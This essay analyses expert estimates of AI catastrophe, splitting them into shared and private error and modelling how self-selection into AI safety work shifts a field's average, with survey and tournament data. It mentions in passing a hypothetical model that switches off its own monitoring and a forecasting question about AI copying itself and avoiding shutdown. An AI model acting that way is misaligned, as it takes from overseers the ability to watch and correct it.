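# Shared Signal and Private Noise in Experts' Estimates of AI Catastrophe

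## What are the shared and private parts of an expert's estimate?

Survey organisers and journalists often ask people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) for their P(doom), the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a paper on a survey of AI experts, named experts' estimates range from 99% to effectively zero. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check these estimates against past outcomes, and readers tend to rely on a survey's average instead.

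Suppose a thousand people who work on AI safety put the chance of AI catastrophe at 25% on average. Most of them have read the same books and essays, and many chose the field because they were already worried. Their average might reflect the evidence, or it might mostly reflect who takes such jobs and what they read as they entered the field.

People who distrust averages of experts' estimates usually have one of two complaints. The first is self-selection, meaning that worried people are more likely to join the field, which raises its average. The second is that the estimates aren't independent. If a thousand people repeat one argument, their estimates are closer to one opinion than to a thousand.

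Two explanations for high estimates of AI risk appear in the comments on *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a LessWrong forum post from about August 2010. The post concerns the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. Somebody cited a survey from a conference on global catastrophic risks, held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, and of extinction through AI at 5%. A commenter called timtyler replied that the respondents thought such risks important enough to attend a conference about them, which made them "a self-selected sample of those with high estimates of p(DOOM)". Another commenter, Rain, suggested that perhaps most people dismiss the danger without thinking, estimates rise as people look into the facts, and the people at the conference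 simply had the most facts.

The post itself comes close to the second complaint. Its writer saw a framework of estimates that supported each other and that no third party had examined. A later forum post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, makes a sharper version of the complaint about the dates by which people expect powerful AI. Its writer suspected that few people who quote a date had worked one out, and that everyone's knowledge of the matter might come from the same ten or so people. One commenter warned that members of a high-trust community who keep updating on each other's opinions risk counting the same evidence twice.

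Self-selection and lack of independence are often raised together as complaints, but they concern different parts of an expert's estimate. Self-selection acts on the part that differs between people, because a field can recruit the more worried only if some people are more worried than others. Lack of independence concerns the part they share, which simple arithmetic can separate from the rest.

### Log-odds and some statistics

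To split an estimate into parts, we need a scale on which the parts add up. Probabilities work badly for this, because ten arguments that each "add 15 points" would take a person past 100%. Log-odds work better. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and by the rules of probability, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds. Taking the logarithm turns this multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

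A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. The log-odds are −4.60 at 1%, −2.94 at 5%, −1.10 at 25% and +1.10 at 75%. An argument that should triple a person's odds adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to their log-odds, wherever they start. It moves someone from 5% to about 14%, or from 25% to 50%.

The log-odds scale has drawbacks. An answer of exactly 0% has no finite log-odds, which complicates the analysis of any survey that includes one. The scale also changes averages. The ordinary average of 5% and 25% is 15%, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives about 12%.

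The mean is the average. The standard deviation measures how far a typical answer lies from the mean. Its square, the variance, is convenient because when unrelated quantities are added together, their variances add too. If answers follow a bell curve with a mean of −2.94 and a standard deviation of 1.5, about two-thirds fall within 1.5 of the mean, which in percentages is between roughly 1% and 19%. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 0 for unrelated quantities and 1 for quantities that rise and fall in exact proportion.

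### One estimate taken apart

Let x be one person's estimate, in log-odds. A simple model of it is

x = θ + c + e

The first term, θ (theta), is the true signal, the log-odds someone would reach by weighing the evidence available to everyone without making mistakes. It reflects the current evidence, not the eventual outcome. The second term, c, is the shared error, a mistake that everyone makes in the same direction. Together, θ and c form the shared part. The last term, e, is the private part, which is whatever differs from person to person.

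By convention, e averages zero over the population, meaning everyone who could have entered AI safety work. If the whole population erred in the same direction, that shared error would be counted in c. The model is a deliberate simplification, not a survey result.

Ines, an invented researcher, estimates a 25% chance of AI catastrophe. The table builds up her number from causes that only the inventor of the example could know.

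| Term | What lies behind it | Log-odds added | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | The evidence open to everybody, correctly weighed | −2.94 | 5% |
| c | A flawed argument that everyone has accepted, which doubles the odds | +0.69 | 9.5% |
| e (knowledge) | Something Ines saw at first hand, which rightly multiplies the odds by 1.5 | +0.41 | 14% |
| e (carelessness) | The rest: a number that felt about right | +0.75 | 25% |

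Neither Ines nor anyone who surveys her can see this table. If the whole population answered, the private parts would cancel and the average would be about −2.25, or 9.5%. That is much closer to 5% than Ines's own answer, but still almost double it. A larger sample would not remove the remaining error, because every answer includes the same shared +0.69. If a field had recruited mainly people with positive private parts, as hers has, the average would be even higher.

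### Shared does not mean true

All the experts may share a component of their estimates that carries no information about the danger, and a component private to one expert may be informative rather than noise.

| | Informative | Mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared** | A sound argument that everyone has read (in θ) | A flawed argument that everyone has read (c) |
| **Private** | First-hand knowledge of a system (in e) | A careless guess (in e) |

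If everyone in the field has read a sound argument that developers cannot yet tell what goals a trained system has, that argument belongs in the top left cell. If a popular analogy between training and natural selection turns out to be misleading, its effect on estimates belongs in the top right. The two feel the same to an expert because all their colleagues accept both. An engineer who has watched an unreleased model switch off its own monitoring has private information. Someone who writes 10% because it sounds serious enough has private noise, and so does someone who misreads the question. Such misreading is probably common, since some surveys reviewed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that answers depend on how the questionnaire defines advanced AI.

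The same paper has an example of movement in the top row. The release of ChatGPT significantly changed how survey participants saw progress towards human-level AI. A public event like this pushes many people's estimates in the same direction at once. We can't tell from the shift alone whether they learned something (a change in θ) or overreacted together (a change in c).

People tend to forget that the private part of an estimate can include real knowledge (the bottom left cell). *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) gives a medical example. One doctor sees only a patient's scan and another sees only the blood test, and each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90%. Someone who saw both results would be more confident, but any average of the two estimates is still 90%. Each estimate is +2.20 in log-odds. If we also assume that both doctors started from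 an even chance and that the tests err independently, the combined evidence is +4.39, or nearly 99%. Averaging out the private part therefore dilutes real knowledge along with carelessness.

The commenters of 2010 look less opposed once their points are sorted into these cells. Timtyler argued that attendance at the conference depended on people's estimates, and Rain argued that the attendees' extra worry was information. Both can be true, because people can enter a field because of what they know. A third commenter, Carl Shulman, mentioned the "unpacking bias", in which people tend to give an outcome a higher total probability when a question lists its separate causes. Every respondent had the same questionnaire, so any upward bias from its format would be a shared error, at least in that survey.

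AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, a page about forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, makes a related division. It treats a person's view as the product of knowledge and of other, somewhat independent factors, such as general optimism. People who start out optimistic about progress seem likelier to become AI researchers, so the experts' dates should be too early for reasons unrelated to expertise. The argument applies only to the extent that forecasts rest on personal judgement, and not to an explicit procedure that others can check for such bias. This is the self-selection complaint applied to dates instead of dangers. But the page separates knowledge from temperament, the columns of the table, whereas the model above separates shared from private, the rows. The difference matters for the engineer with the alarming model. If she changes jobs because of what she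 saw, her private knowledge, rather than her temperament, raises her new field's average.

### What only a group shares

"Common to everyone" is an idealisation, because no argument has reached everyone. Satopää points out that real forecasters' information partly overlaps, so two of them may know something that a third does not. Analysts who follow the local news in Russia and in the United States will know different things about world politics, but each will share much of what they know with others nearby.

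The group-shared part of an expert's estimate is the part that members of one group have in common and outsiders lack. For example, people in AI safety may share a reading list that engineers elsewhere have never opened. Suppose that list adds 0.5 to the log-odds of everyone who works through it. A survey of safety researchers alone would not reveal this shift, because all their answers would have moved by the same amount, but a survey that also included outsiders would show a gap between the two groups.

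The gap would not show whether the reading list was any good. In the data that AI Impacts examined, the median forecast from people who worked on artificial general intelligence (AI meant to match humans across the board) was around two decades earlier than the median from other AI researchers. Selection would produce a gap in that direction, but AI Impacts concedes that expertise is hard to rule out as the cause. The same ambiguity applies to a survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, discussed in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. They surveyed people who work in AI safety and governance, and got more worried answers on average than earlier surveys of AI experts had. These respondents had already devoted their careers to the problem, but they had presumably also thought about it for longer.

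### What a correlation between errors means

Two experts with private parts e₁ and e₂ miss the true signal by c + e₁ and c + e₂. To an observer who does not know c, it is an uncertain quantity, which might be positive or negative. Call its standard deviation κ (kappa), and the standard deviation of the private parts σ (sigma). If the private parts are unrelated to c and to each other, each expert's error has a variance of κ² + σ², of which κ² is common to both. The correlation between the two errors is therefore

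ρ = κ²/(κ² + σ²)

With κ at 1 and σ at 1.5, ρ (rho) is about 0.31, so this observer attributes about 31% of the variance in an expert's error to the mistake that all the experts share. All of e counts as error here, even where it contains real knowledge, because it is a departure from θ.

The formula bears on an argument among philosophers about whether a layperson should "go by the numbers" when experts disagree. Alvin Goldman thinks this is often a bad idea, partly because he holds that an opinion adds no weight unless it is independent of those already counted. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that it is often a bad idea but denies that this principle holds in general. In the model, Coady is right whenever ρ is below 1, meaning that the second opinion is not a perfect copy of the first. The second expert shares c but has a separate private part, so the average of the two estimates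 is less noisy than either, although averaging cannot shrink c.

The correlation here cannot be calculated from a single survey's answers, because c is constant within a survey. Adding 0.69 to every answer shifts the mean but leaves the differences between answers unchanged. The spread of the answers is therefore evidence about σ but not about κ.

So ρ describes an observer's uncertainty as much as it describes the experts. Someone who knew that c was +0.69 could subtract it from every answer. For that person κ and ρ would both be zero, even though the experts' shared error would be just as large. Readers of the same survey can also disagree about ρ. With σ at 1.5, a reader who trusts the field's common assumptions might set κ at 0.5, which makes ρ 0.10. Another, who thinks those assumptions could be badly wrong, might set κ at 2, which makes ρ 0.64. They cannot settle this from the survey's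 answers. They need other evidence about κ, such as a long run of past questions with known outcomes, which would let them see how the shared error varies from one question to the next.

If the observer's κ stays the same, closer agreement among the experts raises ρ. When σ falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and κ stays at 1, each expert's total error shrinks, but ρ rises from 0.31 to 0.80, so averaging the estimates can't reduce most of the error that remains.

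## Why does selection move the average only through the private part?

In the model x = θ + c + e, people differ only in the private part, e, so selection can move a field's average only through e. The shift is larger when e varies more between people and when a smaller share of them enter the field.

### The formula, step by step

Suppose people enter the field if their estimate x is above a threshold t, also in log-odds. Suppose too that joining the field does not change anybody's estimate, and that the private parts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, whatever the value of c. The percentages below follow from these simplifying assumptions and do not come from any survey.

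The shared error c is the same for everyone, so we can treat it as a fixed number. A person enters if θ + c + e is above t, which means that

e > t − θ − c

The right-hand side is the distance from the population's average estimate up to the threshold. Dividing by σ gives

a = (t − θ − c)/σ

which is the same distance counted in standard deviations. If a is 2, only people whose private part is more than two standard deviations above average will enter.

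Now take the average estimate of those who entered. Every entrant has the same θ and the same c, so averaging leaves both unchanged:

field's mean = θ + c + (mean of e among entrants)

The population's mean is θ + c, because the private part e averages zero across the population. The selection bias is the entrants' mean minus the population's mean, so it equals the entrants' average private part. This holds for any distribution of the private parts.

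We need the bell curve only to put a number on that average. Let φ(a) be the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) the proportion of the curve below a, so that 1 − Φ(a) is the proportion of people who enter. The average of all values z above a is the integral of zφ(z) from a upwards, divided by that proportion. Since the slope of φ at z is −zφ(z), the integral comes to exactly φ(a). The average is therefore

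λ(a) = φ(a)/(1 − Φ(a))

in standard deviations, and

field's mean = θ + c + σλ(a)

The selection bias is σλ(a), where σ measures how much people differ and λ (lambda) how selective entry is.

Plant and animal breeders have used λ for decades under the name "selection intensity", because they need to know how far the best tenth of a herd or crop stands above the rest. Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa (2022), in *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection*, credit the formula to an early paper by Smith on choosing plants. *Selection Theory*, lecture slides from the University of New England (UNE) in Australia, calculates λ for the top 10%. The threshold is 1.282 standard deviations above the mean, and the curve's height there is 0.1755. Dividing that height by 0.10 gives a λ of 1.755.

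### How large the bias can get

Suppose a population's estimates centre on 5%, or −2.94 in log-odds, and only the most worried 10% enter the field. If σ is 1.5, the bias is 1.5 × 1.755 = 2.63, so the field's mean is −0.31, or about 42%.

The table shows the same calculation for other values of σ and other shares of entrants. The λ for 1% comes from Groen Kennisnet's *from selected proportion to selection intensity*, a page in a Dutch resource on animal breeding.

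| σ | Half enter (λ = 0.798) | 10% enter (λ = 1.755) | 1% enter (λ = 2.665) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15% | 42% | 74% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 16% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The population's view is 5% in every cell, so the evidence and the shared error are the same throughout. In the bottom row everyone ties, so the field would have to fill its places some other way, such as by lottery.

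Whether or not the private parts follow a bell curve, and however entrants are chosen, a tenth of the population cannot average more than 3σ above the whole. (For a share q, the limit is σ√((1 − q)/q).) So if people barely differ, no recruitment process can produce a field of that size with an average far from the population's.

A bigger simplification is that people enter the field based on their estimate alone. Salary, friends and mathematical talent also affect career choices, and people's estimates may have changed since they joined. Breeders have a similar problem, because they want good genes but can only select on measurements. Their formula multiplies the selection intensity by an "accuracy", the correlation between what they select on and what they care about. The equivalent here is a bias of rσλ, where r is the correlation between the private part of people's current estimates and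 whatever decided who entered. The table shows the extreme case, in which r is 1. If r is 0.5 instead, with σ at 1.5 and 10% entry, the field centres on 16% rather than 42%.

### Limited places or a belief threshold

The table assumes that a fixed share of the population enters. That suits a field with a set number of jobs, all of which go to the most worried people. A field might instead take anyone who is worried enough, as a volunteer movement does. A shared error has very different effects under these two rules.

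With σ again at 1.5 and 10% entry, the threshold is about 26%. If a flawed argument then persuades the whole population and adds 1 to everyone's log-odds, the population's centre rises from 5% to 12.5%.

A shared error of 1 raises everyone's estimate equally, so it doesn't change how people rank by worry. If the field has a fixed number of places, the same people enter. Their mean estimate rises by the full shared error, which moves the field's centre from 42% to 67%.

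With the threshold fixed at 26%, the argument raises the share of people who enter the field from 10% to 27%. It has lifted the newcomers' estimates only just over the threshold, so their entry pulls the field's average down. This offsets part of the increase the argument causes, and the average rises only from 42% to 47%.

| | Before the flawed argument | After, with fixed places | After, with a fixed threshold |
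|---|---|---|---|
| Population's centre | 5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Share who enter | 10% | 10% | 27% |
| Field's centre | 42% | 67% | 47% |

Under the threshold rule, the flawed argument mainly makes the field larger, so someone who followed only the field's average would barely notice it. Growth alone would not show that the argument was flawed, because a sound argument that added 1 to θ would have enlarged the field just as much.

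Selection has not cancelled the error either. The selection bias has shrunk from 2.63 to 1.84, but subtracting the correct 1.84 from the field's mean gives the population's 12.5%, which still reflects the flawed argument.

The threshold rule complicates the claim that the bias vanishes as σ goes to 0. If the threshold stays at 26% while σ falls from 1.5 to 0.75, only about one person in 190 enters, and the entrants' estimates centre on 31%. At a σ of 0.3 practically nobody enters. The bias among those who do enter doesn't shrink to zero, because their estimates are all above 26% by definition. At σ = 0 everyone is on the same side of the threshold, so either everyone enters and there is no bias, or nobody enters and there is no field.

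AI safety probably follows a mix of the two rules. Paid posts are limited in any one year, but people can also study the subject or write about it unpaid, and a more worried public might fund more posts. A shared error would then show up partly in the field's average and partly in its size.

### Agreement among those who enter

Selection also makes a field look more united than the population it came from, because it removes everyone below the threshold. The variance of the entrants' estimates is

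σ²(1 + aλ − λ²)

Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa give an equivalent expression for the variance among selected plants and animals. At 10% entry, the variance is 0.17σ², so the standard deviation among entrants is only 0.41σ.

This makes the bias easy to underestimate. With σ at 1.5, the answers inside the field have a standard deviation of about 0.62. Someone who mistook this figure for σ would calculate a bias of 1.08 instead of 2.63, and would correct the field's 42% down to only 20%, although the population's centre is 5%.

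Under the threshold rule, the factor of 0.17 also describes how the field's mean responds to a shared error. Differentiating the mean with respect to c gives the same expression, 1 + aλ − λ², so at 10% entry a small shared error moves the mean by about 17% of the error's size. The response is weak when the entrants bunch tightly above a fixed threshold. The rise of 1 in the example moved the mean by 0.21, slightly more than 17%, because the proportion grows as more people enter.

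### The same result in statistics and animal breeding

A closely related theorem in statistics concerns n quantities that each follow the standard bell curve, with the same correlation ρ between every pair. If they are ranked from highest to lowest, the average value at each rank is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the quantities were independent.

For a ρ of zero or more, the proof takes one step. Write each quantity as

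√ρ × (common term) + √(1 − ρ) × (private term)

where all the terms are unrelated standard normal variables. The common term is the same for everyone, so it cannot affect the ranking, and over many repetitions it averages zero. Only the private terms remain, multiplied by √(1 − ρ). *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026), a paper on the largest of many correlated quantities, uses this same split.

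The theorem goes back at least to Owen and Steck (1962), *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*. Order statistics are values ranked by size, and moments are averages such as the mean and variance. Owen and Steck showed how to calculate these moments for quantities with any common correlation, including slightly negative ones, from the moments for uncorrelated quantities.

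Applied to experts' estimates, the theorem describes selection from the viewpoint of an observer who does not know the shared error. For that observer, an expert's total error has a standard deviation of √(κ² + σ²). Multiplying this by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the error correlation from the previous section, gives σ. If κ is 1 and σ is 1.5, the total standard deviation is 1.80. An observer who treated the errors as independent would expect a bias of 3.16 when the most worried tenth enter, but the correct figure is 2.63. The theorem fits the rule with a fixed number of places because it concerns people's ranks.

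Selection among siblings illustrates this. *Sibling variation in polygenic traits and DNA recombination mapping*, a genetics paper using UK Biobank data, explains that siblings' genetic scores for a trait such as height centre on the midpoint between their parents' scores. The genetic variance among siblings is roughly half that of the general population, so picking the highest-scoring child from each family gains only about √½, or 71%, of what picking from equally many unrelated children would gain. Tall parents raise the scores of all their children, but this doesn't make it easier to find one who stands out from the others.

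Breeders correct for this when candidates are related. UNE credits the correction to Rawlings (1976): multiply the selection intensity by √(1 − t), where t is the average correlation between candidates. In its example a breeder selects 10 animals out of 100 that come from ten families, and the animals within each family have identical predicted values. The average correlation across all pairs is 0.09, which lowers the selection intensity from 1.730 to 1.649. (The starting figure is below 1.755 because there are only 100 candidates.)

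Even the corrected figure is too high in this example. According to the slides, choosing 10 of these 100 animals amounts to choosing one family out of ten, and the expected best of ten unrelated values is about 1.54. The √(1 − ρ) rule is exact when everyone shares equally with everyone else, but only approximate when people share within groups, as researchers with a common reading list do.

Hill, Caballero and Dempfle (1996), in *Prediction of response to selection within families*, tested Rawlings' formula for the case where a breeder scores each animal against its own family's average. One sibling's high score then lowers the others' scores, so siblings' scores are negatively correlated and the formula raises the selection intensity. With five families of four, the intensity rises from 1.214 to 1.246. In their simulations, the formula gave good predictions here too.

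### The winner's curse

Auctions have a better-known version of the same bias. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield who described it in 1971. Several companies bid for the right to drill on a tract of land that is worth the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates are right on average but vary widely. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, so the winner has usually overestimated how much oil there is. The engineers wrote that a bidder who beats 50 rivals should feel ill about winning.

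Estimates of how much oil a tract holds can vary enough for this to matter. In a 1969 lease sale in Alaska, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Thaler cautions that such figures don't prove anyone bid irrationally, though they are consistent with the winner's curse.

An experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson shows the combined effect of a shared error and selection. They ran 48 auctions in which business students bid on jars of coins or other small objects. Each jar was worth $8, but the students' average guess was $5.13, which was $2.87 too low. The average winning bid was nevertheless $10.01, so the average winner lost $2.01. Averaging all the guesses removes the effect of selecting a winner but leaves the $2.87 error. The average winning bid was closer to $8 than the average guess was because the two effects happened to go in opposite directions.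 For AI risk, the true value is unknown, so nobody can check whether something similar has happened.

A rational bidder avoids the curse by asking what the tract is worth given that every other company valued it less. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a paper on bias and noise in decisions, attributes the curse to evaluators who skip this step. It adds that if bidders have different biases, the auction also selects for bias. In the terms used here, e includes both a habitual optimist's optimism and a one-off slip. The slip may disappear when the person thinks again, but the habit probably won't.

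Members of a field could take the same precaution by lowering their own estimates to allow for having been worried enough to join. If they had all done so already, a reader who corrected the field's average for selection would be correcting twice.

An auction has one winner, but a field can have thousands of members. Marks (2013) covers this case in *The Satisficer's Curse*, finding systematic overvaluation whenever someone chooses an uncertain option because its estimated value is above a threshold, even without rivals. In *Overconfidence and Occupational Choice*, Lazear (2016) applies similar reasoning to careers. People estimate how well they would do in an occupation, and those who overestimate are more likely to enter it. Its members are therefore overconfident on average, even if the estimates were unbiased before anyone chose.

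The closest published parallel to the central result is in Jehiel's *Investment strategy and selection bias* (2017). Jehiel's investors judge a new project by looking up completed projects that make the same impression on them. In one example, high and low returns are equally likely. A high-return project is equally likely to look good or medium to an investor, and a low-return project is equally likely to look bad or medium. A project that looks medium is therefore equally likely to have a high or low return, and costs are high enough that sensible investors fund only projects that look good to them.

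A newcomer now looks back at the projects the investors funded. Half of those projects look medium to the newcomer, and all of them had high returns, so the newcomer concludes that medium projects always succeed. If everyone had the same impression of each project, the funded projects would all look good to the newcomer, and there would be no medium ones to learn the wrong lesson from. Jehiel shows that the over-optimism arises only if people ignore selection and their impressions differ. Giving everyone the same impression corresponds to setting σ to 0 in the model of experts' estimates.

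### What if the worried know something?

If people join AI safety because they have seen something alarming, correcting the field's average for selection might seem to throw their evidence away.

Suppose, in this objection's favour, that the private parts are knowledge without noise. A hundred engineers each test a different AI system for some alarming behaviour. Each test has a 15% chance of finding it if AI is on course for catastrophe, and a 10% chance if not. Twelve engineers find it, and each correctly multiplies their odds of catastrophe by 1.5, which adds 0.41 in log-odds. The other 88 correctly lower their odds by about 6%, or 0.06 in log-odds.

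The twelve alarmed engineers join the field. Combining only their evidence would multiply the odds by 1.5 twelve times, a factor of about 130. But each of the 88 uneventful tests lowers the odds slightly, and together they outweigh the twelve alarms, so all 100 tests combined lower the odds by about 15%.

No engineer in this example made a mistake, but the field's average is still 0.41 above the population's. The field's evidence is badly lopsided because the people with reassuring results stayed out. So selection can bias the average even when the private parts are not noise.

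The objection holds in a different case. Suppose only twelve engineers ran a test, all twelve found the behaviour, and the other 88 never looked. Then no reassuring results are missing, so the field has all the evidence and averaging in the other 88 people would only dilute it. This is close to the commenter Rain's suggestion that the more worried people had more facts. The objection therefore depends on whether people enter the field because they looked into the danger or because of what they found. An average estimate doesn't show which is true. A survey could help by asking people outside the field how closely they have studied the question.

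### Does selection cut both ways?

When forecasters outside AI safety give much lower estimates than people inside it, some readers attribute the gap to selection into the field. A common reply is that selection biases both groups, because if worried forecasters leave to work on AI safety, those who remain will be too relaxed.

That is true, but the two biases are rarely the same size. The private parts average zero over the whole population, so the entrants' total surplus equals the total deficit of those left behind. At 10% entry, the entrants average 1.755σ above the population mean. The other 90% are nine times as numerous, so they average only 0.195σ below it. Groen Kennisnet publishes the same rule for breeders to convert between small and large groups. With σ at 1.5 and a population centre of 5%, the field's average rises to 42%, while the average of those left behind falls only to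 3.8%.

AI Impacts makes this point about forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Part of the gap between optimistic specialists and everyone else must come from the others being too pessimistic, but the others are far more numerous, so most of the bias should be among the specialists. It also notes that sorting people into groups causes a problem only when one group makes a disproportionate number of the predictions. Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% targeted researchers in AI or artificial general intelligence.

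The reply is stronger when the comparison group is small and has lost many members. If half of a group leaves for AI safety, the average of those who leave and the average of those who stay end up 0.80σ on either side of the original average. This might describe the few forecasters who had specialised in AI, but probably not forecasters in general. Forecasters could also have their own selection bias, for example if forecasting attracts people who are sceptical of dramatic predictions. Then their average would be too low even if none had left for AI safety.

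## How much do people still disagree after hearing the same arguments?

The selection bias in a field's average is σλ, so it depends on σ, the standard deviation of the private noise in people's estimates. The examples so far used invented values of σ between 0 and 1.5, but surveys and forecasting studies let us roughly estimate the real value.

The spread of answers in a survey is hard to interpret on its own. Two people may disagree because one has read the case for AI risk and the other hasn't. That gap would close once both had read it, and the more worried person would be the better informed one, as the commenter Rain suspected in 2010. A gap that remains after both have heard the same arguments must have another cause, such as temperament, first-hand knowledge, carelessness or a different way of weighing evidence. The most helpful studies therefore record what people had heard before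 they answered.

### Two surveys from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) keeps a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events a year or two ahead) and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey of the panel from 19 May to 10 June 2026. FRI asked for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The experts' medians depended heavily on the speed of AI progress that FRI told them to assume.

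| Assumed AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Assuming rapid rather than slow progress raises the median estimate for 2100 by 1.7 in log-odds. Two experts could therefore agree completely about the risk in each scenario and still give very different overall estimates because they expect AI to progress at different speeds.

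These medians don't show how far apart the panellists were. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. This result pools every subject the panel had forecast, and the split for catastrophe could be quite different.

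In a February 2026 survey, people about to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields gave their probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3 in log-odds. The full range was 5% to 95%, and nine people answered 70% or more.

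Some of this disagreement is about what words mean. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Different expectations about when human-level AI will arrive explain little of the disagreement. The correlation between the arrival dates respondents expected and their risk estimates was −0.25, so a straight-line relationship accounts for about 6% of the variance in those estimates.

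One commenter objected to the exercise, arguing that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, told them to read memos by central figures in that cluster, polled them, and presented the results as what the field's leaders think. The commenter guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another commenter listed five schools of thought outside the cluster, and an attendee replied that about two and a half of them were "decently" represented.

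The organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people with certain views, but thought the memos had little influence on their answers. Attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and many people had probably answered before reading any.

The complaint about reading matters less for the 25% than for the survey's questions about priorities. The disputed memos argued for more work on the danger of humans using AI to seize power, and someone could accept that without changing their estimate of the total risk. The complaint about invitations applies directly to the 25%. Inviting people with a certain outlook selects on the private part of their estimates, so the 25% is probably too high, and the 1.3 too low, for any wider population.

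### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

In 2022 FRI ran a forecasting tournament in which part of the task was to change other people's minds. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages over four months. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

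The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports a median probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe of any kind, including extinction, the medians were 20% and 9%. The two groups differed most, in percentage points, on AI. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, and even though they could earn money by persuading others.

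Experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely. By one reader's calculation from the tournament's data, the middle 90% of their estimates of the probability of extinction through AI ran from less than one in a million to 37%. The calculation excludes seven people who answered exactly 0.

Participants may not all have heard the same arguments, though. Some who later commented on the results described messy notes, feedback that took more than a week to arrive, and teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous members. One suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another had wanted to set up calls to examine assumptions, which was hard to do in comment threads. In addition, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters left before the end.

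The two groups also had different backgrounds. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a major danger. So the gap between the medians probably reflects influences that members of each group shared, in addition to whatever expertise contributed.

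One result suggests that the private part of the estimates isn't entirely about AI. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Arguments about the goals of AI systems wouldn't explain the higher estimates for nuclear weapons. The pattern could come from a general tendency to expect disaster, a general reluctance to write very small numbers, or reading effective altruist work, which covers all three dangers.

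### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format with fewer people. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them read, forecast and talk to each other for eight weeks. The concerned participants were all domain experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

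| Median chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Gap in log-odds | 5.8 | 5.3 |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds. The discussions may account for only part of that change, because people picked for extreme answers tend to give slightly milder ones when asked again, and many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard during the project. The gap can't serve as an estimate of σ, because FRI chose the two groups for their disagreement, but it is useful to know that most of it remained after the discussions.

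FRI considered whether the participants had failed to engage with each other's arguments and found moderate evidence against this, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, the concerned group opened its own summary with the point that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely, and a commenter who compared the summaries noticed that the sceptics' version left this out.

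FRI also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would narrow the gap between the groups. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

Deeper differences remained. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, and it was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Someone who distrusts long arguments can fully understand one and still hardly change their estimate, so more exposure to the arguments will not remove that kind of disagreement.

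Each person's estimate also seems to depend partly on what their peers think. For both groups, one of the most informative future events was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Relying on peers could be a sensible way to use their knowledge, but it also makes the estimates within a group less independent, as a shared reading list does.

The groups were much closer on a broader question. Over the next thousand years, the median concerned participant saw a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the median sceptic saw 30%. The gap was only 0.4 in log-odds. Both groups gave about a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. But when FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Much of the original gap is therefore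 about timing and which outcomes count.

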